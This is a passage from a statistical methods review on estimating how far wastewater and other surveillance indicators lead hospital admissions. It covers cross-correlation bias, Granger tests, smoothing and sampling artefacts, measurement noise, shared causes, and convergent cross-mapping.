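The term in brackets is the same every week, so the two logged series correlate perfectly at every shift. The true lead $\ell$ affects only that constant, which also contains $B/A$, the number of admissions per unit of virus. An agency that knew this ratio could solve for $\ell$, but with growth of 50% a week, a ratio that is wrong by a factor of two makes the lead wrong by 12 days.

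*Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis* reports the same problem with cases and deaths, and concludes that its method works only once exponential growth has ended and daily cases are near or past their peak. Before that, analysts have to assume a delay. For Italy in early March 2020, assumed delays of one, three and five days gave estimates of the case fatality ratio ranging from 3% to 13%.

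The evidence about timing comes from changes in the growth rate. If the agency misaligns the logged series by $\delta$ weeks, the mismatch in week $t$ is about $\delta g_t$, where $g_t$ is that week's growth rate. A mismatch that is the same every week disappears into the unknown ratio, so only the variation in $g_t$ helps. If the combined noise in the two logged series has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent from week to week, the standard error of the estimated lead is approximately

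$$\text{SE}(\hat\ell)\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_t(g_t-\bar g)^2}}.$$

For a 12-week wave whose weekly growth rate falls steadily from +0.4 to −0.4 (from growing 50% a week to shrinking by a third), with noise of about 30% ($\sigma=0.3$), the standard error of the estimated lead is 2.4 days. If the agency's 12 weeks of data cover only the growth phase, with the rate falling from 0.45 to 0.35, the standard error is nearly three weeks.

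Besides noise, drift in the ratio of admissions to virus can distort the estimated lead. If admissions per unit of virus fell by 5% a week throughout the wave, perhaps because of vaccination, admissions would peak almost five days too early and the lead would look shorter by the same amount. Sampling the same wave more often would not correct this error. A year with two waves has only two peaks and a trough for timing the series, and the drift may differ at each.

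### Flat peaks

Because epidemic curves change slowly over time, the CCF changes slowly with lag. Two sine waves that each peak twice in 72 weeks keep about 98% of their correlation when misaligned by a week.

Real data look much the same. *Evaluation of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 surveillance* (Ohlson, Rehn and colleagues, 2026) compared wastewater from 19 Swedish treatment plants with reported cases over 72 weeks in 2023 and 2024, a period with two surges. The median correlation was 0.80 with no shift and 0.79 with wastewater a week ahead or a week behind. The correlation was highest with no shift for 11 plants, with wastewater a week ahead for five, and with wastewater a week behind for three. For the country as a whole, it was highest with wastewater a week behind, by 0.88 to 0.87. These differences are too small to show that wastewater gives a week's warning in some towns and lags cases by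 a week in others.

A rough calculation shows which shifts the data can rule out. If $r_{\max}$ is the highest correlation, an approximate 95% interval for the lead contains every shift $k$ for which

$$n\,\ln\frac{1-r(k)^2}{1-r_{\max}^2}<3.84,$$

where $n$ is the number of independent errors around the fitted relation. For a typical Swedish plant, the left side is about 3.1 at a shift of one week in either direction, even if all 72 weeks count as independent. The interval therefore includes a one-week lead, no lead and a one-week lag. With 20 independent errors, it would include every shift with a correlation above 0.75. The national series are more informative. Their correlation fell to 0.82 with wastewater a week ahead, which rules out a one-week lead unless there are fewer than about ten independent errors.

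Silva-Magaña, Mazari-Hiriart and colleagues (2025) took 40 samples at one drain in Mexico City over two seasons for *Temporal dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 detection in wastewater and population infection trends*. They interpolated and smoothed the measurements to daily values, then compared them with cases in three nested zones. Their reported lead of six to eight days comes from the largest zone, where correlations were highest. The next table gives the best shift in days for each zone, with its correlation in brackets. Positive shifts mean that wastewater led.

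| Zone and population | Both seasons | April–September 2021 | November 2021–February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 8,458 | 4 (0.498) | −3 (0.678) | 6 (0.922) |
| B, 22,099 | 7 (0.530) | 0 (0.733) | 6 (0.924) |
| C, 43,204 | 7 (0.571) | 8 (0.825) | 6 (0.924) |

In the first season, the same wastewater readings led cases by eight days, coincided with them or trailed them by three days, depending on how many postcodes the analyst included. Silva-Magaña and colleagues list the ten best shifts for each combination, and the correlations at neighbouring shifts often differ only in the third decimal place. In the largest zone over both seasons, the correlations at six, seven and eight days were 0.570, 0.571 and 0.569. For that zone's first season, the formula above allows every lead from 3 to 12 days, even if all 18 samples were independent. The second season had sharper spikes and gives a more precise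 estimate. Assuming ten independent errors from its 22 samples, the interval runs from three to eight days, which excludes zero.

*Estimation of error on the cross-correlation, phase and time lag* (2010) points out that the width of the CCF's peak, which some analysts use as the error on the lag, reflects the signal's autocorrelation. A long, precisely measured record of a slow epidemic would have a broad peak but a well-determined lead.

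A simpler way to avoid false precision is to report a range of shifts. Burnor, Rane and colleagues (2026) did this for California between July 2022 and March 2024 in *Correlations between Wastewater Concentrations of Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses*. They calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, for every shift from 35 days ahead to 35 days behind. They listed all shifts whose τ was within 0.05 of the maximum, and counted wastewater as leading only if every listed shift was a lead.

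By this rule, wastewater led positive influenza tests in three of 18 sewer catchments and trailed them in three, with no clear order in the other 12. Neither wastewater nor influenza hospital admissions clearly led in any of the eight counties with admissions data. The ranges for admissions, which a single best shift would not show, were 15 to 33 days wide, and San Francisco's ran from 15 days ahead to 18 days behind.

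The 0.05 cut-off is arbitrary, and unlike a confidence interval, the range doesn't narrow as data accumulate. For a maximum τ of 0.65 and roughly normal data, the range corresponds to a 95% interval based on about 16 independent errors, which is plausible for two winters. Some ranges also reached the limit of the lags searched. In Yolo County, the share of tests positive for respiratory syncytial virus led wastewater by 28 to more than 35 days, so the data there give no upper limit.

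### Bias towards zero

The usual CCF formula also makes leads look too short. It divides by all $n$ weeks even though only $n-k$ pairs overlap at shift $k$, so it shrinks the correlation more at longer shifts. In a 52-week record, the shrinkage is only 4% at two weeks, but that is enough to move a flat peak to a shorter shift. If both series follow a sine wave with two peaks a year, a true lead of two weeks appears as about 12 days. With one peak a year, it appears as about five days.

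Astronomers have studied this problem because they use the delay between two fluctuating light signals to measure distances around black holes. Welsh (1999), in *On the Reliability of Cross Correlation Function Lag Determinations*, simulated 1,000 observing seasons of 300 days with a true delay of 20 days. Although each season was 15 times as long as the delay and sampled at regular daily intervals, the estimates were too short on average and scattered widely. Many estimates from the standard formula were exactly zero because a slow trend dominated both signals. The measured delay in one galaxy had varied between about 9 and 23 days over eight years, and Welsh argues that records this short could produce such changes even if the galaxy stayed the same.

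He recommends computing the means and standard deviations only from the weeks that overlap at each shift, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. Subtracting a straight line from each series first greatly improves the results of the standard formula.

The bias toward a lead of zero can be severe during growth. Two logged series that climb in a straight line for 12 weeks correlate perfectly at every shift if the analyst uses only the overlapping weeks. The standard formula instead gives 1 with no shift, 0.75 at one week and 0.51 at two, so it peaks sharply at zero whatever the true lead.

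This may explain why the choice of shift seemed to matter far more when Ohlson and colleagues analysed a seven-week rise and a seven-week decline in Sweden. In the rise, the national correlation fell from 0.99 with no shift to 0.64 with wastewater a week ahead, and the median across plants fell from 0.84 to 0.57. For two straight lines of seven points, the standard formula gives 0.57 at a one-week shift. If the study applied that formula within each window, most of the apparent evidence against a lead in these windows comes from the formula. Ohlson and colleagues warn that autocorrelation and shared trends may have influenced the results in the short windows, and they treat the correlations as descriptive.

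### Searching many shifts

Reporting the best shift also distorts the test for a relation, because the highest of many correlations will be large even when the series are unrelated. The size of this distortion depends on how similar the correlations at neighbouring shifts are. In the agency's example, with $\phi=0.8$ in both series, the sample correlations at neighbouring shifts have a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.8 between neighbouring weeks of the data. Two unrelated series will therefore often produce a smooth peak in the correlations that looks like evidence of a relation.

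If the agency searches from four weeks behind to four weeks ahead, at least one of the nine correlations between unrelated series will fall outside the correct band of ±0.58 about 13% of the time, compared with 5% for a single shift. The search would find a correlation as strong as the agency's 0.45 between unrelated series nearly 30% of the time, compared with 13% for a shift chosen in advance. Prewhitening makes the correlations at different shifts nearly independent, so the same search on prewhitened series with the usual band would give a false positive about 37% of the time.

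The remedy is to give surrogate series the same advantage:

1. Fix the range of shifts before looking at the data.
2. Find the largest correlation over that range in the real data.
3. Make surrogates that keep the autocorrelation of one series, and find each surrogate's own largest correlation over the same range.
4. Calculate the p-value from the number of surrogate maxima that are at least as large as the real one.

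A common mistake is to find the best shift in the real data and then compute the surrogates' correlations at that shift only. This compares the highest of nine correlations in the real data with a single correlation from each surrogate, which makes the p-value too small. Searching all nine shifts in each surrogate corrects this, but the test still shows only whether the series are related. A small p-value doesn't mean that the length of the lead is known precisely.

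Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, analysed one of the longest wastewater records, 345 samples from Montpellier in France over five and a half years. They interpolated the readings to daily values and compared them with 15 health indicators at 46 shifts, from 30 days ahead to 15 days behind. They then tested the correlation at each best shift with a *moving block bootstrap*, which resamples stretches of consecutive days to preserve short-term autocorrelation. The correlation was not significant in 26.7% of cases.

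Wastewater led in 83% of the significant best shifts, but the search covered twice as many leads as lags. If the correlation curve were flat and its peak fell at random, wastewater would still lead about 65% of the time. The longest reported lead, 30 days before deaths, is also the longest the search allowed. The bootstrap tested the correlation at a shift that the analysts had already picked as the best, so it gives no interval for the shift and doesn't correct for the search across shifts.

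The average lead was longer for hospital indicators (19 days) than for indicators based on positive tests (10 days), as expected from the course of the disease. For hospital admissions and deaths, shifting the data also turned some non-significant correlations into strong ones, so some lead is plausible for these outcomes. For the other indicators, shifting mostly improved the correlations only slightly. Liabeuf and colleagues describe the curves as "rather flat" and note that they had shown wastewater's lead only retrospectively.

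### Intervals for the lead

A bootstrap can give an interval for the lead if the analyst estimates the shift afresh in each resample. For weekly data, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each week, make a row that holds admissions for that week and the wastewater readings at every shift under consideration.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive rows at random, with replacement, until the sample is as long as the original. Each row keeps its true alignment, and blocks of several weeks preserve most of the autocorrelation.
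3. Compute the correlation at every shift and record the best one.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded shifts.

The spread of the recorded shifts is often more informative than the best shift. *Time-Delay Recovery in AGN Reverberation Mapping via Mutual Information* (2026) applies a related method to light from galaxies, repeating the whole analysis on 150 draws of 80% of the points. For one well-behaved pair of signals, the delays clustered within about 0.17 days on either side of their central value. For some X-ray signals, the curve had several broad peaks and the delays scattered so widely that the paper concludes no reliable lag exists.

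A year of surveillance data gives the bootstrap little to resample, since eight-week blocks divide 52 weeks into only six or seven pieces. If one piece contains the only sharp peak, about a third of the resamples will leave it out, and the shifts estimated from them will be close to arbitrary. The resulting interval will be very wide, as it should be, because the whole estimate depends on one event. The bootstrap can also make the interval too narrow. Welsh warns that resampling a single record doesn't show how much the lag would vary between records, and doesn't remove the bias towards zero.

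Astronomers disagree about which point of the CCF to record. *On Uncertainties in Cross-Correlation Lags and the Reality of Wavelength-Dependent Continuum Lags* (Peterson et al., 1998) recommends the centroid, the average shift weighted by the correlations around the peak, because the peak's position is harder to interpret physically. In Welsh's simulations, the centroid was more biased than the peak. The centroid scatters less but is systematically too small, which makes it a poor choice for forecasters, especially if the lead is only a few days.

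The analyst can also time the peaks directly, by fitting a smooth curve to each logged series around each wave and estimating when it peaked, with a standard error. The lead is the difference between the two peak times. For the 12-week wave above, this gives the same standard error as the earlier formula, 2.4 days, and a 95% interval of nearly five days either way, so the interval for a true lead of four days would include zero. In *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy*, wastewater peaks came on average 5.2 days before peaks in cases, while the lag was 4.25 days for hospitalisations and six for intensive care. The lead over hospitalisations should be longer than the lead over cases, so differences of a day are probably within the error.

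Timing past peaks precisely doesn't determine how long the lead will be in the next wave. Suppose wastewater peaked four days before admissions in one wave and ten days before in another. The average lead is seven days, but with only two values its 95% confidence interval runs from about −31 to 45 days. If the average and spread stayed the same, it would take four waves for the interval to exclude zero.

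When the data can't determine the lead, the agency can take it from clinical records, as for the truncated time-shift test, and check whether that lead fits the data. There may be a lead even if the interval includes zero. In Sweden, all but one of the plants sampled wastewater only on Mondays, while the case counts covered whole weeks, and Ohlson and colleagues note that a lead of a few days could have appeared as no lead.

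## Smoothing, sampling and measurement error

Besides the choice of sampling day, routine ways of preparing the data can lengthen a lead or create one where none exists.

### Moving averages

Hospitals and laboratories report less at weekends, so analysts often smooth daily counts before comparing them. A trailing average replaces each day's value with the mean of that day and the $k-1$ days before it. These values are on average $(k-1)/2$ days old, so the smoothed curve lags the raw one by about three days for a 7-day average and ten for a 21-day one. If an agency applies a 7-day trailing average to daily admissions and leaves the wastewater readings raw, the apparent lead of wastewater over admissions grows by three days. Smoothing only the wastewater readings shortens it by three days. If both series get the same average, the delays cancel, which is one reason Mellor and colleagues advise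 using the same method, preferably with the same settings, for both.

*Early detection of pertussis related activity by wastewater surveillance* repeated its cross-correlations with moving averages of two, three and four weeks to see whether the lead depended on the window. The window can matter a good deal, since lengthening a trailing average from two weeks to four on only one of the series would shift the lead by a week.

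A centred average has no such delay, because it uses as many later days as earlier ones. The 7-day centred average for a Monday includes readings up to Thursday. This is harmless in a plot of a past epidemic, but it invalidates a test of prediction. Suppose that wastewater matches admissions exactly on the same day, and so has no lead. The centred average of wastewater dated three days ago covers the seven days up to and including today. The first six of those values are known from past admissions, so a Granger regression with enough lags can subtract them and recover today's admissions exactly.

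Splines and other fitted curves also use future data, though less visibly, because later readings affect the estimate for every day near them. This matters most around a peak, where the smoothed estimate draws on the subsequent decline, which a forecaster working at the time cannot see. The smoothing settings also matter. Mellor and colleagues cite work by You and colleagues in which different spline models made the same cross-correlation positive or negative when the data contained a long-term trend.

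Smoothing also adds autocorrelation. After a 7-day average, neighbouring values of uncorrelated daily noise have a correlation of 0.86 because they share six of their seven days. For two unrelated noise series smoothed this way, a year of daily data has an effective sample size of about 77, and the usual significance band gives a false positive 37% of the time.

Cliff and colleagues found that such filters also inflate the false positives of Granger tests. With a 7-day average, for example, tomorrow's average equals today's plus one-seventh of the difference between tomorrow's count and the oldest count in today's window. A regression on past averages cannot recover that oldest count exactly, so an indicator that merely echoes old counts can improve the prediction and produce a false positive.

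Suppose daily admissions vary independently around a constant mean, and an indicator copies them two days late with added noise of equal variance. The indicator cannot help forecast the raw counts. But when the analyst predicts the 7-day average of admissions from its own last seven values, adding the indicator reduces the error variance by at least 18%. With a year of daily data, a test with seven lags would detect an effect of this size almost every time, and the agency would mistake a lagging indicator for a leading one.

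Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2018) show in *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations, and Subsampling* that filtering the target does not create Granger causality if the filter uses only the target's own present and past values and the analyst could undo it from past filtered values. This result does not cover a 7-day average, which erases any pattern that repeats every week. It does not cover a plain delay either. In one of their examples, an indicator copies the target two steps late. Delaying the target by three steps, as slow reporting might, makes the indicator lead the delayed series by one step.

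### Beds and other running totals

Occupied beds, which always trail admissions, behave like a moving average of them. If $a(t)$ is the rate of admissions and $L$ the length of stay, the expected number of occupied beds is

$$B(t)=\int_0^\infty P(L>u)\,a(t-u)\,du.$$

The weight $P(L>u)$ is the share of patients who stay longer than $u$ days. Averaging $u$ with these weights gives the mean delay between admissions and beds:

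$$\text{delay}=\frac{E[L^2]}{2E[L]}=\frac{E[L]}{2}\left(1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}L}{E[L]^2}\right).$$

The result comes from queueing theory. Eick, Massey and Whitt studied this time lag in *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue* (1993). *The Analysis of Queues with Time-Varying Rates for Telecommunication Models* (Massey, 2002) applies the formula to the gap between peak arrivals and peak load in telephone networks.

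Influenza patients in Wales stayed in hospital for eight days on average in the winter of 2024–2025, according to Welsh Government's *Science Research Evidence*. If every patient stayed exactly eight days, those in hospital on a given day would have been admitted four days earlier on average, and admissions would appear to lead bed occupancy by four days. The delay is longer when stays vary around the same average, because long-stay patients make up a larger share of occupied beds than of admissions. If stays follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of discharge is the same every day, the delay is eight days. If 90% of patients stayed four days and the rest stayed 44, the mean would still be eight days, but admissions would lead bed occupancy by 13 days. Massey warns that a few very long stays can create enormous lags even when the average stay is modest.

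The formula gives the mean delay, but the gap between the two peaks also depends on the shape of the wave. Massey shows that the two are equal when arrivals follow a quadratic curve. *Flattening the Curve* (Palomo, Pender and colleagues, 2020) calculates the gap for a bell-shaped wave of COVID-19 patients. If every patient stays equally long, the gap is exactly half the stay. If stays are exponentially distributed, the gap is always shorter than the mean stay, and much shorter in a sharp wave. For exponential stays with a mean of ten days, the gap was 2.9 days when the wave had a standard deviation of two days and 4.5 days when it had a standard deviation of four. For a more typical winter wave, with a standard deviation of three weeks and a mean stay of eight days, the formula in the paper gives 7.2 days. Such a lead can still help a hospital plan its beds.

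Wastewater levels are partly a running total of past infections, because infected people shed virus for days or weeks. Shedding delays wastewater relative to new infections, which shortens its lead over hospital admissions. Its lead over occupied beds is longer because patients stay in hospital after they are admitted. Mellor and colleagues make this point about a Canadian study that compared wastewater with both new cases and occupied beds.

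The delay in a running total also depends on the phase of the epidemic, because older infections make up less of the total when numbers are growing. If shedding times are exponentially distributed with a mean of eight days, and the two curves are scaled to equal area, the wastewater curve trails the infection curve by 6.6 days when infections grow by 50% a week and by 10.7 days when they shrink by a third a week.

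In *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway*, Amato, Hyllestad and colleagues (2023) found that weekly wastewater data correlated best with the clinical indicators at a lead of one to two weeks while the main wave was rising, and at about zero while it was falling. Shedding could explain only part of that difference. The analysis covered 30 weeks, split into a rising and a falling part, so each estimate of the lead rests on few points and could easily be wrong by a week.

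### Weekly data

Weekly data cannot resolve a lead of a few days. In one campus study cited by Mellor and colleagues, researchers used Monday's wastewater reading to represent the whole week and compared it with the week's average of daily cases. If the week runs from Monday to Sunday, the average centres on Thursday, three days after the sample. The two series will then match best with no shift for any true lead between about −0.5 and 6.5 days, even with perfect data. A best shift of one week would mean a lead of anywhere between 6.5 and 13.5 days. Results such as those in *Multi-source COVID-19 surveillance in Fujian, China*, where a shift of one week barely beat no shift, give even less information about the lead in days.

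Some analysts try to gain precision by interpolating weekly samples to daily values. This turns a year of 52 weekly samples into 358 daily values and shrinks the usual significance band from ±0.27 to ±0.10, but it adds no information. If the two series are unrelated weekly noise and the interpolation is linear, the correct band is about ±0.29, and the ±0.10 band would give a false positive 48% of the time.

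Linear interpolation also puts future information into the daily series. If samples are taken every Monday, the interpolated change from Monday to Tuesday is one-seventh of the change to the following Monday. A Granger regression that includes both days therefore has enough information to determine the next Monday's reading six days before that sample is taken. Cross-correlations are less affected, because a straight line treats the samples before and after each day symmetrically and does not systematically shift the peak. Carrying each sample forward until the next one uses no future data, but the values are then three days old on average. When the target is weekly, Mellor and colleagues prefer to convert a daily indicator to weekly values.

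Converting daily data to weekly values avoids inventing data, but it can make a one-way relation look two-way. If the true wastewater level follows a daily random walk and admissions follow it exactly with a three-day lag, then in daily data, past admissions add nothing to a forecast of wastewater that already uses past wastewater.

Weekly averages hide when in the week a change happened. If the wastewater average is higher than the admissions average for the same week, the virus level probably rose towards the end of the week, because admissions reflect levels from three days earlier. A late rise means that next week's wastewater average will probably be higher still. Past admissions therefore help predict wastewater. In this example they remove about 17% of the error, roughly twice what a one-lag test needs for significance on 52 weeks of data. Wastewater also helps predict admissions,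 so the Granger test results look like feedback.

Granger warned in 1969 that a one-way mechanism could look like feedback if the sampling interval was too long, although Barnett and Seth point out that he meant feedback within the same period. Anderson and colleagues constructed an example in which one series has no predictive value for another until the analyst drops every second observation. They also cite Chambers and McCrorie, who found that summing data over longer periods could turn one-way causality into two-way causality.

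Infrequent sampling can also make a real relation undetectable. Barnett and Seth analysed a model in which one signal drives another after a fixed delay. Once the sampling interval exceeded the delay, the measured Granger causality decayed exponentially as the interval grew. The decline was uneven. The effect nearly vanished at some intervals, while at others sampling less often made it easier to detect. They were concerned with brain recordings, but weekly counts with a true lead of three days also fall in the range where the decay occurs, because the sampling interval is longer than the lead.

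### Noise in the measurements

If the target series is noisy, its past values track the epidemic poorly, and adding almost any second measurement of the same epidemic will improve a forecast based on them, even if that measurement doesn't lead the target.

Suppose that wastewater and weekly admissions both measure the current level of infection, neither leads the other, and the signal and noise are the same as in the earlier differencing example. In a regression with one lag, adding last week's wastewater reading reduces the squared error in predicting admissions by 12%, because two noisy readings give a better estimate of last week's level than one. With 52 weeks of data, wastewater would be significant in the Granger test about three-quarters of the time.

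Testing in the other direction would find admissions significant equally often, since the two series are interchangeable. Longer lags help only partly, because even with unlimited lags wastewater would still remove almost 8% of the forecast error. More data makes the problem worse, because the improvement in the forecast is real and a longer record detects it more reliably. Ten years of weekly data would produce a significant result in both directions almost every time.

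Paul Newbold showed in 1978 that measurement errors can produce artificial feedback between series. Anderson and colleagues later established which errors do so. Noise in the indicator alone cannot create false Granger causality from the indicator to the target, but noise in the target almost always does if the underlying series are related at all. When the target is noisy, neither a positive nor a negative result for the measured series shows whether the underlying series have the same relation.

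Small amounts of noise create little false causality if the indicator neither leads the target nor moves with it in the same period beyond what their pasts explain. Anderson and colleagues prove that the spurious gain in prediction then shrinks roughly with the square of the noise variance. In their example, the indicator follows the target one step late, and after they add noise to the target, the indicator would reduce the prediction error by less than 1%. Two measurements of the same epidemic in the same week do not meet this condition, and the false lead is then much easier to detect. In the agency's example, wastewater would still reduce the error by about 7% even if admissions had half as much noise variance.

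A significant Granger result can therefore mean that wastewater data are worth adding to a forecast without meaning that they give early warning. That may be enough for a forecaster, but an agency that wants to know how many days of warning it would gain needs other evidence, such as forecasts at several horizons.

Real wastewater readings are noisy enough for this to matter. Amato and colleagues report temporary fluctuations in the Norwegian data that did not appear in any clinical indicator. They could not tell in real time whether a higher weekly value was due to more infections, chance or an error between the sewer and the laboratory.

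### Growth rates from noisy wastewater

In *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation* (2025), Ewan Colman and Rowland Kao modelled the noise in wastewater readings instead of smoothing them. They used samples taken two or three times a week at 121 Scottish treatment plants between February 2021 and February 2023. They object to smoothing partly because it can distort turning points, where an early warning is most useful.

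Their model treats each reading as the sum of contributions from many infected people, some of whom shed far more virus than others. The readings then vary around a mean $f(t)$ with variance $Df(t)$, where $D$ measures how uneven the contributions are. The mean follows an exponential curve whose growth rate can change at certain dates. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a single exponential curve to the first few readings.
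2. Add the next reading and re-estimate the parameters.
3. Try a new change in the growth rate somewhere since the last one, and keep it if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, by more than a chosen threshold.
4. Repeat until no readings remain, recording the latest growth rate at each step.

Each estimate uses only the readings taken up to its date, so the method avoids the future information that centred averages include. But the threshold acts much like the width of a smoothing window. With a low threshold, the method detected growth earlier but produced more false alarms, in which the estimated growth rate soon reversed. The number of predicted waves was very sensitive to the threshold below 6 and fairly stable from 8 upwards. Colman and Kao recommend values between 6 and 8 and used 8 in their comparison with hospital admissions.

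That comparison covered the ten largest catchments. On average, the growth rates from wastewater and admissions correlated best when wastewater was two days ahead. Wastewater led at only six of the ten sites, and if leads and lags were equally likely, it would lead at six or more 38% of the time. Colman and Kao warn that the two-day lead is only an average and that the method may sometimes detect a change in wastewater after it appears in admissions.

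Although they applied the same threshold to both series, the resulting delays need not be equal. If the growth rate jumps from zero to $g$ per day, a new change point improves the log-likelihood after $T$ days by roughly

$$\frac{g^2T^3}{6\sigma^2\tau},$$

where $\sigma$ is the relative noise in each reading and $\tau$ the number of days between readings. Take growth of 50% a week and a threshold of 8. Wastewater readings every two and a half days with 50% noise would reveal the change after about 21 days. Daily admissions with 30% noise, typical of about ten patients a day, would reveal it after 11. By this rough calculation, the method could cost wastewater ten days relative to admissions, so the two-day average may understate its true lead. It also means that the estimate would change if the plants sampled more often. Lowering the threshold offers little relief, because halving it shortens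 the wait by only about a fifth.

The cause of the noise is still uncertain. Rain can dilute the sewage, but higher flow was associated with lower readings at only five of the 15 sites with enough flow records, and the effect was small. Colman and Kao suspect that most of the variation comes from clumps of virus that never mix fully with the water, so one heavily infected person can dominate a sample. They propose running two samplers at the same plant, half an hour apart. The differences between the paired readings would measure the noise directly, and analysts could use them to estimate how much of a Granger result comes from noise.

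## Shared causes and transmission dynamics

An indicator can lead a target it does not influence, even when both are measured perfectly, because the two may respond to the same cause at different speeds.

### Two copies of one curve

Let $I_t$ be the number of new infections in week $t$. Suppose that wastewater levels reflect infections one week earlier and admissions reflect infections two weeks earlier:

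$$x_t=a\,I_{t-1},\qquad y_t=b\,I_{t-2}.$$

Substituting one into the other gives $y_t=(b/a)\,x_{t-1}$, so last week's wastewater reading predicts this week's admissions exactly. The CCF peaks at one week, and the Granger test rejects its null hypothesis. In the other direction, past admissions add nothing to a forecast of wastewater readings, because those readings reflected the same infections a week earlier. The tests would give the same results if virus in the sewers caused the admissions.

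This pattern mostly persists with realistic noise. If infections have a week-to-week autocorrelation of 0.9 and the noise in each series has a quarter of the signal's variance, adding last week's wastewater measurement to a one-lag forecast of admissions reduces the error variance by 34%. With 52 weeks of data, a reduction of 8% is enough for significance.

The usual remedy is to include the shared cause in the regression, but adjusting for a noisy measurement of it removes only part of its effect. If the agency knew the true number of infections two weeks ago, wastewater would add nothing, but nobody counts every infection. If the agency instead used the result from two weeks ago of a weekly survey that measures infections with the same amount of noise as wastewater, adding wastewater would still remove 14% of the remaining error, and the test would be significant in nearly four out of five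 52-week records.

A forecaster can still use the wastewater data, as long as infections continue to affect both series in the same way. Cobey and Baskerville (2016) point out in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease* that prediction is useful even without knowledge of the underlying system, because anyone can check whether the forecasts come true.

Unlike forecasting, an intervention relies on a change in one part of the system affecting another. Suppose that influenza cases tend to rise before cases of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) fall. Vaccinating people against influenza could increase RSV cases if influenza infection temporarily protects against RSV, but would not if the two viruses merely respond differently to winter. An agency planning a vaccination campaign needs to know which is true, but a lead-lag test can give the same result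 in both cases.

### Omitted variables

Analysts can adjust for a shared cause only if they have thought of it. Economists met this problem when they used Granger's test in a dispute about money and income. According to Econlib's *Biography of Christopher Sims*, Milton Friedman argued that changes in the money supply cause changes in income, noting that money often rises first. James Tobin replied that people hold more money when they expect their income to rise, so money can move first even if it has no effect on income. His 1970 article, "Money and Income: Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc?", uses the Latin name for the fallacy that whatever comes first must be the cause.

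In 1972, Christopher Sims applied Granger's test to postwar American data. Past money helped predict income, but past income did not help predict money, which seemed to support Friedman's view that changes in money cause changes in income. In 1980, Sims added a short-term interest rate to the analysis, and money lost most of its power to predict postwar output. A natural interpretation is that interest rates affect both the amount of money people hold and, later, output, so money had predicted income in the first test because it carried information about the missing interest rate. Another omitted variable could change the result again, and no test on the included series can rule this out.

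Media coverage can play the same role for web searches. People search for symptoms they have, but also for symptoms they have just read about. On 16 March 2020, a German newspaper published an interview in which the virologist Hendrik Streeck described loss of smell and taste as symptoms of COVID-19. *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data* (Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues, 2020) examined Google searches for these symptoms in 17 countries. In 15 of them, searches began to rise in the week of the first media reports or the week after, although the countries were at different stages of the epidemic.

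The searches may still have contained some information about infections. Before the interview, their correlation with daily new cases was 0.80 in Italy and 0.74 in the United Kingdom, but about zero in Germany and the United States. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues suggest that searches mostly reflect real symptoms when cases are common and media coverage is stable. This is plausible, but the correlations cover only a few weeks when cases were growing, and two unrelated series that were both rising would also correlate strongly.

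Sato, Mano and colleagues (2021), in *Need of care in interpreting Google Trends-based COVID-19 infodemiological study results*, re-tested symptom searches against COVID-19 case counts in Japan and eight English-speaking countries. They used weekly data from October 2017 to October 2020 for 54 English and 60 Japanese keywords. They removed the trend and yearly season from each search series, differenced the case counts and ran Granger tests with a correction that limits the share of false positives among significant results. A median of 10 keywords per country were significant, compared with 33 for ordinary correlations without the correction. "Loss of smell" was significant in all nine countries.

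Sato and colleagues then added the weekly number of Japanese articles that mentioned each keyword. "Loss of smell" and "sense of smell", the only two keywords that had been significant in Japan, no longer were (p = 0.257 and 0.384). The researchers had enough media data to do this only for Japan.

Despite these results, the searches may still have contained information about infections. Search volume and media coverage followed almost the same curve in Japan, so the regression could barely separate their effects, and the test may have lacked power. The record also contains only about 40 weeks of real information, because COVID-19 data began in January 2020 and the researchers filled in the preceding 120 weeks with zeros. The errors were therefore close to zero for most of the record and large at the end. Lach found excess false positives in a milder version of this situation, so some of the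 keywords that passed the first test, before the adjustment for media coverage, may have been false positives.

### Transfer entropy and convergent cross-mapping

Epidemics are also nonlinear, because new infections depend on the product of the numbers of infectious and susceptible people. Some researchers therefore use tests that do not assume a linear relation.

*Transfer entropy* generalises the Granger test. It measures how much an indicator's past reduces uncertainty about the target's next value, once the target's own past is known:

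$$T_{x\to y}=H(y_t\mid \text{past }y)-H(y_t\mid \text{past }y,\ \text{past }x).$$

Here $H$ is the conditional Shannon entropy, which is high when many different values are about equally likely. For normally distributed series, transfer entropy is half the Granger measure $\ln(\sigma_R^2/\sigma_F^2)$. In the agency's earlier test, with residual sums of squares of 100 and 85, it would be about 0.08. For other data, transfer entropy can also reflect nonlinear relations, but the analyst has to estimate the probabilities, usually by comparing each week with the most similar ones, which takes many observations. A shared cause distorts transfer entropy in the same way as a Granger test, because both measure only whether one series adds information about another.

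*Convergent cross-mapping* (CCM), which George Sugihara and colleagues introduced in 2012, looks for evidence of a cause in the history of its effect. If humidity affects the spread of influenza, the recent course of an influenza epidemic should contain traces of recent humidity, and an analyst could use influenza data to reconstruct humidity. Influenza has no effect on the weather, so humidity data should contain no traces of influenza.

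The theory comes from the mathematics of deterministic systems, in which the present state fully determines the future. Over time, such a system settles into a fixed set of states called an *attractor*, such as a repeating cycle. Takens' theorem, published in 1981, shows that enough past values of one variable can identify the state of the whole system. To test whether humidity drives influenza, the analyst proceeds as follows:

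1. For each week, list the current influenza value and several earlier ones. The length of the list, $E$, is the *embedding dimension*.
2. Find the $E+1$ other weeks with the most similar lists. Leave out weeks close in time, which would match simply because of autocorrelation.
3. Average the humidity in those weeks, giving more weight to closer matches. The average is the reconstructed humidity.
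4. Calculate the correlation between reconstructed and actual humidity, known as the *cross-map skill*.
5. Repeat with more weeks available for matching. If humidity drives influenza, the matches become closer and the skill increases, which is the "convergence" in the method's name.

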